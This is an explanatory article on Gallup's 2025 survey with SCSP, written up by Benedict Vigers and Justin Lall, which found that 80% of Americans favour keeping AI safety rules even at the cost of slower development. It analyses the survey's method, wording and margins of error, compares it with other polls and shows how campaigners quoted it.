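# Benedict Vigers and Gallup's polling on American attitudes to AI safety

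## Benedict Vigers, Gallup and the making of the 2025 survey

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults said the government should maintain rules for artificial intelligence (AI) safety and data security, even if that means developing AI more slowly. Benedict Vigers and Justin Lall of Gallup reported the result in September 2025 in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Gallup carried out the survey in partnership with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US nonprofit concerned with technology and national security.

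AI safety usually means efforts to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident or through misuse. A common argument against binding safety rules is that they take time and money to obey, so a country that imposes them may fall behind one that does not. Asking people only whether they want AI to be safe therefore reveals little about whether they would accept slower development in exchange. The 80% comes from a trade-off question, which makes people choose between safety rules and speed of development. How far to trust the answer depends partly on who asked the question and how they found the respondents.

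### Vigers and his articles on AI

Vigers writes about public opinion in general, and AI is a small part of his output. In August 2025, his Gallup staff page, *Benedict Vigers*, listed him as a senior global news writer in London with more than 50 published articles. He works mainly on the Gallup World Poll, which surveys opinion in countries around the world. He also helps clients analyse research and explain it to policymakers, academics and the public. He joined Gallup in 2022 from the BBC, where he was a senior researcher for BBC News and the World Service. He has degrees in geography from King's College London and in architecture and urban studies from Cambridge, where he studied the politics of urban regeneration around large sporting events.

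Vigers has written at least two Gallup articles on AI, both with Lall and both based on the same survey. The September article deals with safety rules. The other, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, covers foreign attacks, autonomous weapons and military uses of AI. Semafor reported its findings on October 7 in *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025). In both articles, Vigers and Lall report what people answered and recommend no law. They come closest to giving an opinion at the end of the September article, where they write that public trust will help shape which rules survive. Vigers doesn't say in either article how strictly he thinks governments should regulate AI.

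The sources cited here do not show that Vigers did more than this. The articles present findings from a longer report, *Reward, Risk, and Regulation: American Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. *Key takeaways on Americans’ use and knowledge of and trust in AI* (Uchida, 2025), a summary for the nonprofit-information service Candid, quotes the report's authors without naming them, so it does not show that Vigers was one of them. Gallup has also published AI studies in which he has no byline. In *Justin Lall and Rama Elluru on Public Opinion of AI*, an episode about the survey on SCSP's NatSec Tech podcast, Lall spoke for Gallup and Elluru for SCSP.

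### SCSP and its interest in the answers

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, founded SCSP in October 2021. He had just finished chairing the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and which produced a 756-page report. Miller (2021) explained in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* that the commission's team planned to continue its work at SCSP with Schmidt's backing.

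According to SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), its task is to make recommendations that strengthen America's "long-term global competitiveness" as AI and other new technologies change national security, the economy and society. Its board is bipartisan and leans heavily towards defence. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was on it from the start, and Michèle Flournoy, Nadia Schadlow and Mac Thornberry have also served. The Schmidt family funds SCSP, which is a private foundation and a subsidiary of another, the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation.

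The survey's sponsor, SCSP, wants the United States to stay ahead in AI. If that had biased the results, one would expect them to favour speed, but the 80% figure points the other way. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a person can want both American leadership and safety rules, and SCSP may have been content with either answer. The sponsor's interests are easier to see in the choice of subjects. The survey included questions on rival countries, alliances and whether AI will improve the selection of military personnel, which a survey about AI in ordinary life would not obviously need.

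They are visible in the publicity too. Vigers and Lall put safety in their headline, while the report's announcement in Gallup's *Press Releases* is titled "New SCSP-Gallup Report Finds Americans View AI as a National Priority". Both headlines describe the same data fairly, but a reader who saw only one would get a rather different idea of public opinion from a reader who saw only the other.

Public descriptions of the survey do not make clear who wrote the questions. NatSec Tech calls it a "joint poll", while the web address of SCSP's post about it contains the words "we commissioned a poll with Gallup". Commissioning suggests that SCSP ordered the work and presumably paid for it, but staff at either organization could have drafted the questions, and Vigers and Lall do not say who did. Such arrangements are routine for Gallup, which lists studies with more than twenty outside partners, including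 the Walton Family Foundation on teachers' working lives and PetSmart Charities on the cost of veterinary care. SCSP worked with Gallup again on a second survey, of 3,152 adults, in June 2026.

### From the Gallup Panel to 3,128 answers

Gallup recruits its respondents long before anyone writes a questionnaire about AI. They belong to the Gallup Panel, a standing group of US adults who have agreed to answer the company's surveys. Gallup (2025), in the notes to an earlier AI study, says it recruits members by dialing random landline and mobile numbers and by drawing random postal addresses. Nobody can join by clicking on an advertisement, which is how many cheaper online panels recruit. People who volunteer for surveys may be unusual in ways that nobody can measure. With random recruitment, Gallup knows roughly what chance each adult had of being invited, so it can apply the ordinary mathematics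 of sampling, although many people refuse the invitation.

Uchida reports that 3,128 adults completed the SCSP-Gallup survey online in April and May 2025. The results came out about four months later, and Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reported them on September 17. The online format may be a particular drawback for this subject, because people who seldom use the internet are less likely to answer a web survey and probably also less likely to use AI.

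Gallup then weights the answers, counting some people's more than others' so that the sample matches the population. The targets for characteristics such as age come from the Current Population Survey, a large government survey of American households. If adults under 30 make up 20% of the population but only 100 of 1,000 respondents, each of those 100 counts as two people and each of the other 900 as eight-ninths of a person. This corrects the age balance, but a fifth of the result then depends on 100 people, and an unusual answer from any one of them affects the result twice as much as it would without weighting.

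This is why weighting widens the margin of error, the range around a survey figure that allows for the chance involved in drawing a sample. For a simple random sample of $n$ people, in which a share $p$ gives a certain answer, the usual margin at the 95% confidence level is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $n = 3{,}128$, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. That would place the true figure between 78.6% and 81.4% if every respondent were weighted equally.

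Weighting makes a survey less precise. A standard way to approximate the loss is to square the sum of the weights and divide by the sum of the squared weights. The result is the size of an unweighted sample that would be equally precise. In the example with the under-30s it is 900, so the correction reduces precision as much as losing a tenth of the interviews would. Real surveys correct for several characteristics at once and lose more precision. Gallup (2026) confirms, in the notes to a June 2026 poll, that its published margins include the effect of weighting.

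The earlier AI study shows roughly how large the effect is. It had 3,975 respondents, and Gallup put its maximum margin of error, which applies to a result of 50%, at 2.6 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a maximum margin of about 1.6 points. The published margin is therefore about 1.67 times the simple one, which means the 3,975 interviews were about as precise as 1,420 unweighted ones.

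Vigers and Lall give no margin of error for the 80%, but if weighting reduced the SCSP-Gallup survey's precision by about as much, the 1.4-point margin rises to roughly 2.3 points. For a figure near 50% the margin would be close to 3 points, and for a group making up a third of the sample, about 5. These are estimates, since no two surveys need exactly the same weights, but they are good enough to show that sampling error is too small to change the headline result. It could easily account for a gap of a few points between, say, Republicans and independents.

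The margin of error covers only random sampling error. Gallup warns in the same notes that question wording and practical difficulties can also introduce error and bias, which no formula can quantify. Wording is the larger concern for a question that asks people to weigh two desirable things against each other in a single sentence.

### What Gallup had already asked about AI

The SCSP-Gallup survey built on an earlier AI study that Gallup had conducted with Telescope, an organisation that backs products and policies meant to soften the disruption from new technology. Gallup surveyed 3,975 adults for the earlier study between November 26 and December 4, 2024, and published the results on January 15, 2025.

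Only 36% of respondents said they had used a product with AI in it during the past week, yet 99% had used at least one of six common products that contain it. Many respondents were therefore giving opinions about a technology they did not realise they were using, which is a reason to read every other poll on the subject with caution.

Most Americans nevertheless held the government at least partly responsible for reducing harms from AI, Gallup found: 96% for threats to national security, 88% for the spread of false information, 82% for violations of data privacy and 68% for lost jobs. On national security, 62% wanted the government rather than businesses to take the lead. On other issues people preferred shared responsibility, and 63% thought government and business equally responsible for protecting personal data. Republicans and Democrats held similar views. Age made more difference than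 party, at least on work, with 78% of young adults expecting AI to harm job opportunities within five years, compared with 45% of those aged 65 and over.

As Gallup reports these questions, respondents could hold the government responsible for everything on the list without having to accept any drawback. The trade-off question of the following spring introduced one, slower development, and this is its main addition to what Gallup already knew.

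A few weeks after the SCSP-Gallup fieldwork, Gallup asked a broader question about AI. KCMO Talk Radio's *Gallup Poll* (2025) dates the poll to June 2–15, and Gallup's *AI*, an article without Vigers's byline, reported the results. Respondents chose whether AI is "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements" that people will learn to use to improve their lives, or a break with earlier technology and a danger to people and society. They split evenly, 49% to 49%.

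The tie is a little less informative than it looks because each option combines two claims. No option fits someone who thinks AI is both unprecedented and wonderful, or someone who thinks it is one more harmful invention in a long series. Answers to other questions in the poll were less evenly split, with 59% expecting AI to reduce the need for humans to do important or creative work and 64% planning to resist using it for as long as possible.

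Of those who used generative AI (programs such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) every day, 71% called AI just another advance, compared with 35% of those who never used it. Gallup suggested that acceptance might grow as use spreads. That may be right, but a single survey cannot rule out the opposite explanation, that people who were at ease with AI took it up first. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) also gives the idea little support, as it reports much more use of AI than a year earlier but hardly any change in trust.

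The even split can also be compared with the 80%, because both polls aimed to represent the same population and took place only weeks apart. If 80% of adults wanted the government to keep safety rules for AI even if that slowed progress, and 49% saw AI as an ordinary technological advance, then at least 29% held both views, give or take the margins of error.

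## September 2025: most Americans choose safety rules over speed

Respondents to the SCSP-Gallup survey were asked whether the government should "maintain" its rules on AI safety and data security, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or put the fastest possible development first, "even if it means reducing rules for AI safety and data security". Vigers and Lall report that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure.

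Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents. The 9-point difference is probably too large to be explained by sampling error, but large majorities of all three groups supported the rules. Vigers and Lall also found majority support in every other main group they examined.

### Who should write the rules and test the systems

Almost everyone (97%) agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. They agreed much less about who should write the rules: 54% chose the US government, 53% chose companies working together on a shared set, and 16% would let each company write its own.

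Those three figures add up to 123%, so people must have been able to give more than one answer. The near-tie at the top is therefore not an even split between supporters of government regulation and supporters of self-regulation. At least 7% must have chosen both, since 54% and 53% add up to 107%, and the true overlap could be much larger. Someone who chose both might, for instance, want Congress to set general duties and the industry to work out technical standards.

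The 97% is also weaker evidence of support for legislation than it looks, because people who want companies to regulate themselves can agree that there should be rules. The 80% needs the same caution. While 80% wanted the government to maintain safety rules, only 54% wanted it to write rules for AI companies, so at least 26% of adults, about a third of those who chose rules over speed, held the first view without the second.

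Some of them may have been happy for the government to keep existing rules but not to write new ones. Others may simply have wanted rules to exist, and the trade-off question didn't let them choose rules made by industry. The 54% figure is more relevant to anyone arguing for a new federal law, although people gave that answer without being reminded that rules might slow development.

Opinion on testing was clearer. Asked who should evaluate the safety of AI systems before release, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. If these are shares of all respondents, they add up to an average of 1.57 answers per person, compared with 1.23 on rule-making, so people were more willing to choose several testers than several rule-makers. At least 20% wanted both independent experts and the government to run tests.

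Although 37% of Americans favored company testing, at most 28% can have wanted companies to test without independent experts, since 72% wanted those experts involved.

The 72% result comes closest of the survey's safety findings to describing a policy, because it specifies who should do the testing and when. But respondents did not say whether the tests should be compulsory, who should choose and pay the experts, or what should happen to a system that fails. Their answer is compatible with a law that bans the release of unsafe systems, and also with a voluntary scheme in which companies hire outside testers and then decide for themselves whether to release a system.

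### Trust in AI and support for rules

Gallup also asked how much people trust AI to make fair and unbiased decisions. Only 2% trusted it fully and 29% somewhat, while 40% distrusted it somewhat and 20% fully. Uchida adds that 46% of AI users trusted it, compared with 23% of non-users, though 49% of users distrusted it.

Fairness is only one worry people might have about AI. Someone could trust a program to judge loan applications fairly and still fear that terrorists will use AI to design a weapon, while someone else could think AI is hopelessly biased but not especially dangerous.

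Vigers and Lall connect these answers with the trade-off question. Of the people who favoured maintaining rules, 30% trusted AI, compared with 56% of those who favoured speed. The group favouring speed is small, at around 280 people, and its margin of error is probably about 10 points allowing for weighting, but the 26-point gap is too large to put down to chance.

The correlation between distrust of AI and support for safety rules does not show that distrust makes people want rules. People who already think AI needs regulating may pay more attention to stories about biased systems, and so trust AI less. A third factor could also explain both answers. Regular users of AI trust it more, and if they also want better tools sooner, using AI could produce both the trust and the preference for speed. An experiment could test whether trust affects the preference by giving a randomly chosen half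 of the respondents a reason to trust AI more, then comparing the two halves' answers to the trade-off question.

The two percentages are also easy to read backwards. They give the share of each camp that trusts AI. To judge how much trust matters to the 80%, one needs the share of trusting people who want rules. That follows from Bayes's rule, the standard formula for turning a conditional probability round:

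$$P(\text{rules}\mid\text{trust})=\frac{P(\text{trust}\mid\text{rules})\,P(\text{rules})}{P(\text{trust})}=\frac{0.30\times0.80}{0.31}\approx0.77.$$

By this calculation, about 77% of people who trust AI want to maintain the rules, compared with 81% of everyone else. Rounding in the published figures could move either number by a few points, so it is unclear whether the two groups differ on this question. Support for speed differs more, at about 16% among people who trust AI and 6% among the rest.

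Even if distrust of AI causes support for safety rules, it could explain only a small part of that support. If everyone answered as the people who trust AI did, the share favoring rules over speed would fall only from 80% to about 77%. Vigers and Lall write that the preference for rules "aligns with" low trust in AI. That is true of the country as a whole, but most people who trust AI also prefer rules.

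### Which rules, and what kind of safety

The trade-off question combines AI safety with data security. A respondent who worried about stolen bank details but had no other concerns about AI would sensibly choose to keep the rules. There may be many such people, since most people in Gallup's 2024 study held the government at least partly responsible for data privacy. AI safety is less familiar than data privacy. Uchida reports that only 8% of adults called themselves very knowledgeable about AI, so many respondents probably had no settled idea of what "AI safety" covers. Gallup could have separated the two subjects by asking half the sample about each.

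Respondents could choose to "maintain" the rules or accept fewer of them, but they could not ask for stricter ones. The 80% therefore includes both people who think current rules are about right and people who think they are far too weak. The wording may also have favoured maintaining the rules a little, because people tend to be reluctant to give up what they already have. It is hard to know which rules respondents thought they had, since the United States had no general federal law on AI safety in the spring of 2025. Vigers and Lall acknowledge part of this problem, noting that the poll "did not explore which specific AI rules Americans support maintaining".

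For these reasons, the 80% is weak evidence about attitudes to catastrophic risks, such as mass deaths or humans losing control of AI systems. Some respondents no doubt had such disasters in mind, but others may have been thinking of faulty self-driving cars or chatbots giving children bad advice, and the results don't separate the two groups. A later poll came closer to the subject. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports for the polling centre AP-NORC that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

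The 80% in Gallup's poll accepted slower development, but they did not endorse a pause. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of Americans supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so it has an obvious interest in high figures. Still, the gap between its two results means that roughly one adult in ten would accept heavy regulation but not a pause, so it would be wrong to count all of Gallup's 80% as supporters of a pause.

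Gallup's question is even further removed from any particular bill. A bill has to specify which systems it covers, what their makers must do and who will enforce it, and each of these choices can lose supporters. Someone who only wants companies to report data breaches and someone who wants the government to license the most powerful models would both have chosen safety rules. The question also refers to "the government" without distinguishing Washington from the states, so the answers don't show whether people want federal law to override state laws, which is known as pre-emption.

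A proposal to cut existing rules on AI safety and data security so that American companies could move faster would be very close to the option that 9% of adults chose.

### Slower development at no stated cost

Gallup did not tell respondents how much slower AI would develop or what they would lose as a result. Someone willing to wait ten years for better AI and someone willing to wait only ten weeks would both have chosen the rules. Someone who does not believe that safety rules slow development would also have chosen them, because the phrase "even if" does not require respondents to believe that they do.

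Many people may not have seen a slowdown as a sacrifice, since someone who fears losing a job to AI gives up nothing obvious by choosing the slower option. Uchida reports that 61% of respondents expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, while 12% expected the reverse. Asked about businesses over the next ten years, 47% thought AI would destroy more than it creates, and 19% thought it would create more than it destroys.

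That cannot be the whole explanation, because many respondents also expected benefits from AI. In the same survey, 62% thought it would raise productivity at work and 53% thought it would boost economic growth. Since 80% preferred to keep the rules, at least 42% of adults must have preferred this while also expecting higher productivity. They had something to lose from delay, though they may not have thought about it when they answered.

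When the survey asked about several AI policies, 41% supported workforce training and education, 40% more government funding for AI research, 23% tax incentives for AI companies and only 17% reducing regulation. The low support for deregulation strengthens the main result, since nothing in Uchida's description of the options suggests that less regulation would mean less safety.

Fewer than half of respondents chose even the most popular policy on the list. People were choosing sparingly, so the 83% who did not choose deregulation did not necessarily oppose it. The 17% who chose deregulation is nearly double the 9% who chose speed in the trade-off question. Perhaps some people like the idea of less regulation until they learn that it would mean losing safety rules, but the two questions differ too much in form to be sure. The 40% who chose research funding show that many Americans want the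 government to promote AI as well as restrain it.

Another company's poll, worded differently, found much the same preference. In May 2025, Axios' *Americans to business* reported an Axios Harris survey in which 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted companies to develop it quickly, even if that led to mistakes.

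The Harris poll's wording favours caution, because few people like to say they support mistakes. But it does not mention rules, the government or data security, so those words cannot explain the result, and most of the doubts about Gallup's phrasing do not apply. The poll cannot show support for regulation, because the 77% could include people who want companies to take care voluntarily.

The Harris majority is smaller than Gallup's nine in ten among people who took a side, but the two surveys seem to have treated undecided people differently. The Harris figures add up to 100%, and Axios doesn't mention any undecided respondents. If Gallup had made its unsure 11% choose, support for the rules would have been between 80% and 91%, and the bottom of that range is close to the Harris result.

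Axios also broke the answers down by generation. Support for going slowly was 91% among baby boomers, 77% in Generation X, 63% among millennials and 74% in Generation Z, the youngest group. Generation Z was more cautious than millennials, so support for going slowly did not simply rise with age.

A better description of the drawbacks of safety rules might have lowered the 80% support that Gallup found. But even if everyone who was unsure had chosen speed, raising its share to 20%, three in every eight supporters of the rules (30% of all adults) would also have had to switch to produce a tie.

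The drawback of safety rules that politicians mention most often is the risk of falling behind China, and some evidence suggests that this risk affects public opinion. An earlier survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, found that the prospect of China leading the world in AI could soften support for restrictions, though fast development remained a minority position. Competition had a similar effect on a different question in the SCSP-Gallup survey. Vigers and Lall report that support for developing autonomous weapons rose from 39% to 53% when respondents considered that other nations might develop them first. A 14-point shift from safety rules to faster development would still have left the rules ahead by 66% to 23%.

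## What the survey found on rival countries, allies and AI weapons

President Donald Trump argued against slowing down in September 2026, telling reporters that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, an article by Swartz (2026) for the polling company Change Research, reports that Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI "czar", have also argued that regulation could make the country lose its lead. TIME attributes much the same argument to technology executives and lobbyists.

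American safety rules would not bind Chinese developers, who could use any delay to catch up. If the leader in AI gains a large military and economic advantage, even a modest delay could be very damaging. Someone can believe this and still want AI to be safe, and Trump himself said that guardrails were possible.

The argument works only if leadership in AI matters, the United States is ahead or at least in contention, and safety rules would slow it down enough to change its ranking. The SCSP-Gallup survey covers public opinion on the first two points, but none of its published results shows whether people believe that rules would make the country lose its place.

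### A race that most people want to win

Vigers and Lall report that 85% of adults surveyed agreed that global competition for the most advanced AI is already under way, and 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80% chose safety rules over speed, at least 59% must have wanted both the lead and the rules. That is about three-quarters of the people who chose the rules, so indifference to the race cannot explain most of their answers.

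Only 12% of respondents said the United States was moving ahead of other countries, while 22% said it was falling behind, 34% said it was keeping pace and 32% were unsure. These options describe movement more than position, so someone who thinks the United States has a large but shrinking lead could reasonably answer "falling behind". Just 15% were confident that the country would have the most advanced AI in ten years' time. Semafor compared that with a Gallup result from 1965, when nearly half of Americans thought their country was ahead of Russia in the space race. However, it is harder to be confident about the next decade than about the present, which the 1965 question covered.

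Vigers and Lall's two articles refer to "other countries" and "foreign governments" but don't mention China. Semafor added the reference to China in its report. Many respondents probably thought of China, but others may have thought of Russia, or may have wanted American companies to be the best in the world, ahead of British and Japanese ones too. The 79% therefore does not measure how much Americans want to beat China.

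A different survey from the same spring, by the research organisation RAND, did name China. It asked 2,000 adults to rate, from 0 to 10, how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI, and how concerned they would be if China did. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% gave a score of at least 6 on each question, while 37% gave a 10 for the importance of American leadership and 38% gave a 10 for concern about China. People who knew more about AI rated American leadership as more important, even after RAND allowed for age, sex and education, but they were no more concerned about China. RAND concludes that people want the United States to lead largely because they see opportunities in the technology, and that concern about China comes from broader views of China.

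Older people care much more about the United States leading in AI. Uchida reports that 26% of respondents aged 18 to 29 called it "very important" for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, compared with 40% of those aged 30 to 39, 55% of those aged 40 to 64 and 64% of those aged 65 and over. Given the population's age structure, these figures imply that about half of all adults hold this view. Unfamiliarity with AI is an unlikely reason for young people's lack of interest, because they use AI more than older people do and, in RAND's survey, people more familiar with AI were more likely to want the lead.

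### Pew's figures a year later

In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how China and the United States compared in developing AI. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 36% thought China was more advanced, 12% thought the United States was, 18% rated them about equal and 33% were unsure. Even Republicans and people who lean Republican were more likely to put China ahead (30%) than the United States (17%), so many of Trump's supporters do not share his view that the United States is leading.

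Gallup's and Pew's questions differ in nearly every respect, so the rise from Gallup's 22% to Pew's 36% does not show that Americans grew more pessimistic over the year. The British firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries and got a quite different result. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026) reports that just over half of the Americans surveyed still saw their country as the dominant AI superpower. "Dominant superpower" may make people think of wealth and large companies, while "more advanced" suggests the quality of the technology. A third of Pew's respondents were unsure, so many people probably have no settled view and are influenced by the wording.

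Pew also found that 43% of adults considered it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) shows that a further 34% called it somewhat important. Including them brings the total to 77%, close to Gallup's 79%, so the 43% figure alone doesn't show a sharp fall in the desire to lead. In both surveys, most Americans would like their country to lead, and about half, or slightly fewer, feel strongly about it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a similar level of concern about competing with China.

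Pew found a similar age pattern to Gallup's. In Pew's survey, 26% of adults under 30 said leadership was extremely or very important, the same share that chose "very important" in Gallup's. Pew's figure rose to 56% among those aged 65 and over. Pew also found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats gave one of those two answers.

### Working with allies and dealing with rivals

Gallup also asked respondents about partners for developing AI. Vigers and Lall report that 42% preferred a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% a smaller group of the closest allies and 14% working independently. About a quarter chose none of the three.

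Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to favor the broad coalition (58% to 30%). But only 19% of Republicans wanted the country to work alone, so the parties differed more over how many allies to work with than over whether to have any.

This matters to the argument about losing the lead, because a group of countries that share research, chips and perhaps rules could move somewhat more slowly than one country acting alone without falling behind. But the difficulty would remain, because China would not be part of the group and an agreement among allies would not restrict it.

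The question about partners did not offer a joint slowdown with a rival as an option, so the 42% does not measure support for a treaty with China. The nearest evidence comes from the earlier poll by America's New Majority Project, in which 74% of Americans, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. People can distrust the Chinese government and still support an agreement. Countries often sign arms treaties with governments they distrust, and include inspections for that reason. The poll's summary gives no result for an agreement with inspections.

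### Foreign attacks and the effect on national security

The second article by Vigers and Lall reports that 87% of adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within the next 20 years, including 43% who thought it very likely. The belief was common across demographic groups. Such broad agreement is not surprising, because 20 years is a long time and an "attack" could mean anything from a stolen database to a swarm of armed drones.

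It is less clear what they would want the government to do. A person who expects such an attack might want the country to develop AI faster so that it has better defences, or might want stricter data security to make the attack harder. At least 67% of adults must have both expected an attack and preferred to keep the rules.

Opinion on the overall effect on national security was close to even: 37% said advancing AI would make the risks better and 41% said worse, with 15% expecting a neutral effect. To check whether the 4-point gap means anything, one needs the margin of error for the difference between two answers to the same question:

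$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1+p_2-(p_1-p_2)^2}{n}}.$$

The margin of error for these figures is about 3.1 points before weighting and roughly 5 points after, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Adults under 40, women, Democrats and people who do not use AI were more pessimistic, while men, Republicans, AI users and those aged 65 and over were more optimistic. The sharpest contrast was between adults under 30 and those aged 65 and over. The older group also cares most about the US leading in AI, which makes sense if they see American AI as a protection.

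People were more positive about specific military tasks. More respondents expected AI to improve threat detection, the quality of intelligence analysis and the safe and efficient use of weapons than expected it to make them worse. They were more evenly split on military strategy and the selection of personnel. Between 20% and 32% said they did not know, depending on the task.

### Autonomous weapons and the effect of a rival

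Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person directing each strike. The prospect of other nations building them first raised support for American ones from 39% to 53% and cut opposition from 48% to 32%.

Vigers and Lall describe support for these weapons as conditional on other nations developing them first. Support reaches a majority only under that condition, but the 39% of adults who make up most of the supporters were in favour before hearing about other countries. Roughly a third of adults remained opposed even if other nations developed the weapons first.

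The trade-off question on safety rules did not mention that a rival might get ahead. The weapons result is a reason to doubt that 80% would still have favored keeping the rules if it had, though the two cases are not quite alike. Dropping safety rules is a much less direct response to a rival with better AI than building a weapon is to an enemy who has one, and someone who fears foreign hackers might want even more to keep the data security rules.

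In a closer test, America's New Majority Project asked respondents to choose between limiting AI development and letting it go quickly, then to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and then to choose again. Support for limits fell by 16 points and support for speed rose by 14. In Gallup's survey, opposition to autonomous weapons also fell by 16 points and support rose by 14. The match is partly luck, but it suggests that a reminder about rivals can change the answers of about one adult in seven. Repeating a question after presenting a new argument may also exaggerate the effect, because respondents may feel that they are supposed to reconsider.

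Other pollsters have named a rival country in their questions. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News survey that asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *What does the public think about AI?*, went further in a Public First survey by offering the option of responsible development even if countries like China took the lead.

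| Survey | What the question said about rivals | Caution or rules | Speed or leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, spring 2025 | Nothing | 80% | 9% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Speed would keep the US ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| America's New Majority Project, first answer | Nothing | 66% | 19% |
| America's New Majority Project, second answer | China might become the world leader | 50% | 33% |
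| Dupont and colleagues, 2024 | Countries like China might take the lead | 35% | 43% |

The Fox News result shows that mentioning China is not enough to overturn the preference for caution. Support for caution was lowest where the question said it might give someone else the lead. The surveys also differ in date and sample, so the table cannot isolate the effect of that wording. A more recent poll goes against the pattern. Swartz reports that in April 2026 a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if this might give China the lead. More Republicans supported than opposed regulation on those terms.

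A Politico poll in September 2026 found less support for caution. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes its finding that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity, yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. The 80% is therefore probably close to the most support that safety rules can attract, and a question that explicitly mentioned losing the lead would probably get a lower figure. Whether a majority would still support the rules seems to depend on the wording.

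Gallup's figures show a limit to how far the belief that a rival is gaining turns people against rules. When surveyed, 22% of adults already thought the United States was falling behind, while only 9% of all adults chose to develop AI faster at the expense of safety rules. Even if everyone who chose speed also thought the country was falling behind, about six in ten of those who thought so did not choose speed.

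## From late 2025 to December 2026: use in policy debates and newer surveys

Campaigners were citing the 80% figure within weeks of its publication. In *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), Demand Progress cited it that October in opposing a bill by Senator Ted Cruz. The group said the bill would let AI companies "bypass and even potentially gut federal safety rules". It had previously campaigned against a Cruz proposal to block enforcement of state and local AI laws for ten years.

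That description comes from an opponent. Swartz reported Cruz's broader argument that regulation could make the United States lose its lead in AI. The AI Policy Institute notes in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that sceptics of regulation also argue that AI is already speeding up drug discovery, giving more people access to legal and medical expertise, and letting small businesses work on a scale once reserved for large ones. These sceptics say premature rules would forfeit these gains.

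### How campaigners paraphrased the question

Demand Progress wrote that 80% of Americans want the government to "prioritize the safety of AI", even if that slows the technology down. Gallup had asked about maintaining rules for AI safety and data security. By leaving out data security, Demand Progress counted people who were mainly worried about their personal information as supporters of AI safety. It also left out "maintain", which made a wish to keep existing rules look like a more general demand.

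The second omission probably weakened Demand Progress's case. If the bill would do what the group said, a finding that people want to keep existing rules is more relevant than a finding that they care about safety. But even the exact wording would not have settled whether people opposed the bill, because Gallup's alternative was fewer rules for everyone, and some people who reject that might accept supervised exemptions for particular companies.

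The same press release also included Demand Progress's own poll, for which the Bullfinch Group surveyed 1,700 registered voters online from September 6 to 11, 2025. In that poll, 57% wanted more government oversight of AI companies, even if AI progressed more slowly. That is 23 points below Gallup's figure, although both pollsters mentioned slower progress as a drawback.

The word "more" in Demand Progress's question is the most likely reason for the gap. People content with the present rules could choose to maintain them in Gallup's survey, but had no reason to tell Demand Progress they wanted more oversight. The phrase "government oversight" may also put off people who distrust the government, whereas few people object to data security. Gallup surveyed all adults, not just registered voters, which could explain some of the gap.

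Differences between the samples are unlikely to explain most of the variation, because the same 1,700 voters' answers varied almost as much. In Demand Progress's poll, 79% wanted companies to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. That question, as the group reports it, mentioned neither the government nor a slowdown. The 57% figure is more useful to anyone proposing new regulation, and it is close to the 54% in Gallup's survey who wanted the US government to write rules for AI companies.

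*Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, an April 2026 memo from the consumer group Public Citizen, quoted Gallup much more accurately. It kept both "maintain" and "data security" and gave the figures for each party. But it opened by claiming that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment" and support "aggressive regulation or prohibition", which goes well beyond Gallup's findings. Gallup's respondents chose slower development, and 40% of them wanted the government to spend more on AI research.

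Public Citizen also made a small statistical mistake when it called the 2% of adults who fully trust AI to make fair decisions "a figure within the poll's margin of error", which suggests that the true figure could be zero. The published margin is for results near 50%, and the margin shrinks as results approach zero. For a 2% result in a sample of 3,128, it is about half a point before weighting and perhaps 0.8 points afterwards. Roughly 60 people gave that answer, so the true share is not zero.

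### State laws and federal pre-emption

Public Citizen used the same Gallup figures for another purpose in an undated web version, *Years of Polling Show Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, probably from late 2025. At the time, Public Citizen opposed both an attempt by congressional Republicans to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill and an executive order against such laws that the White House was preparing.

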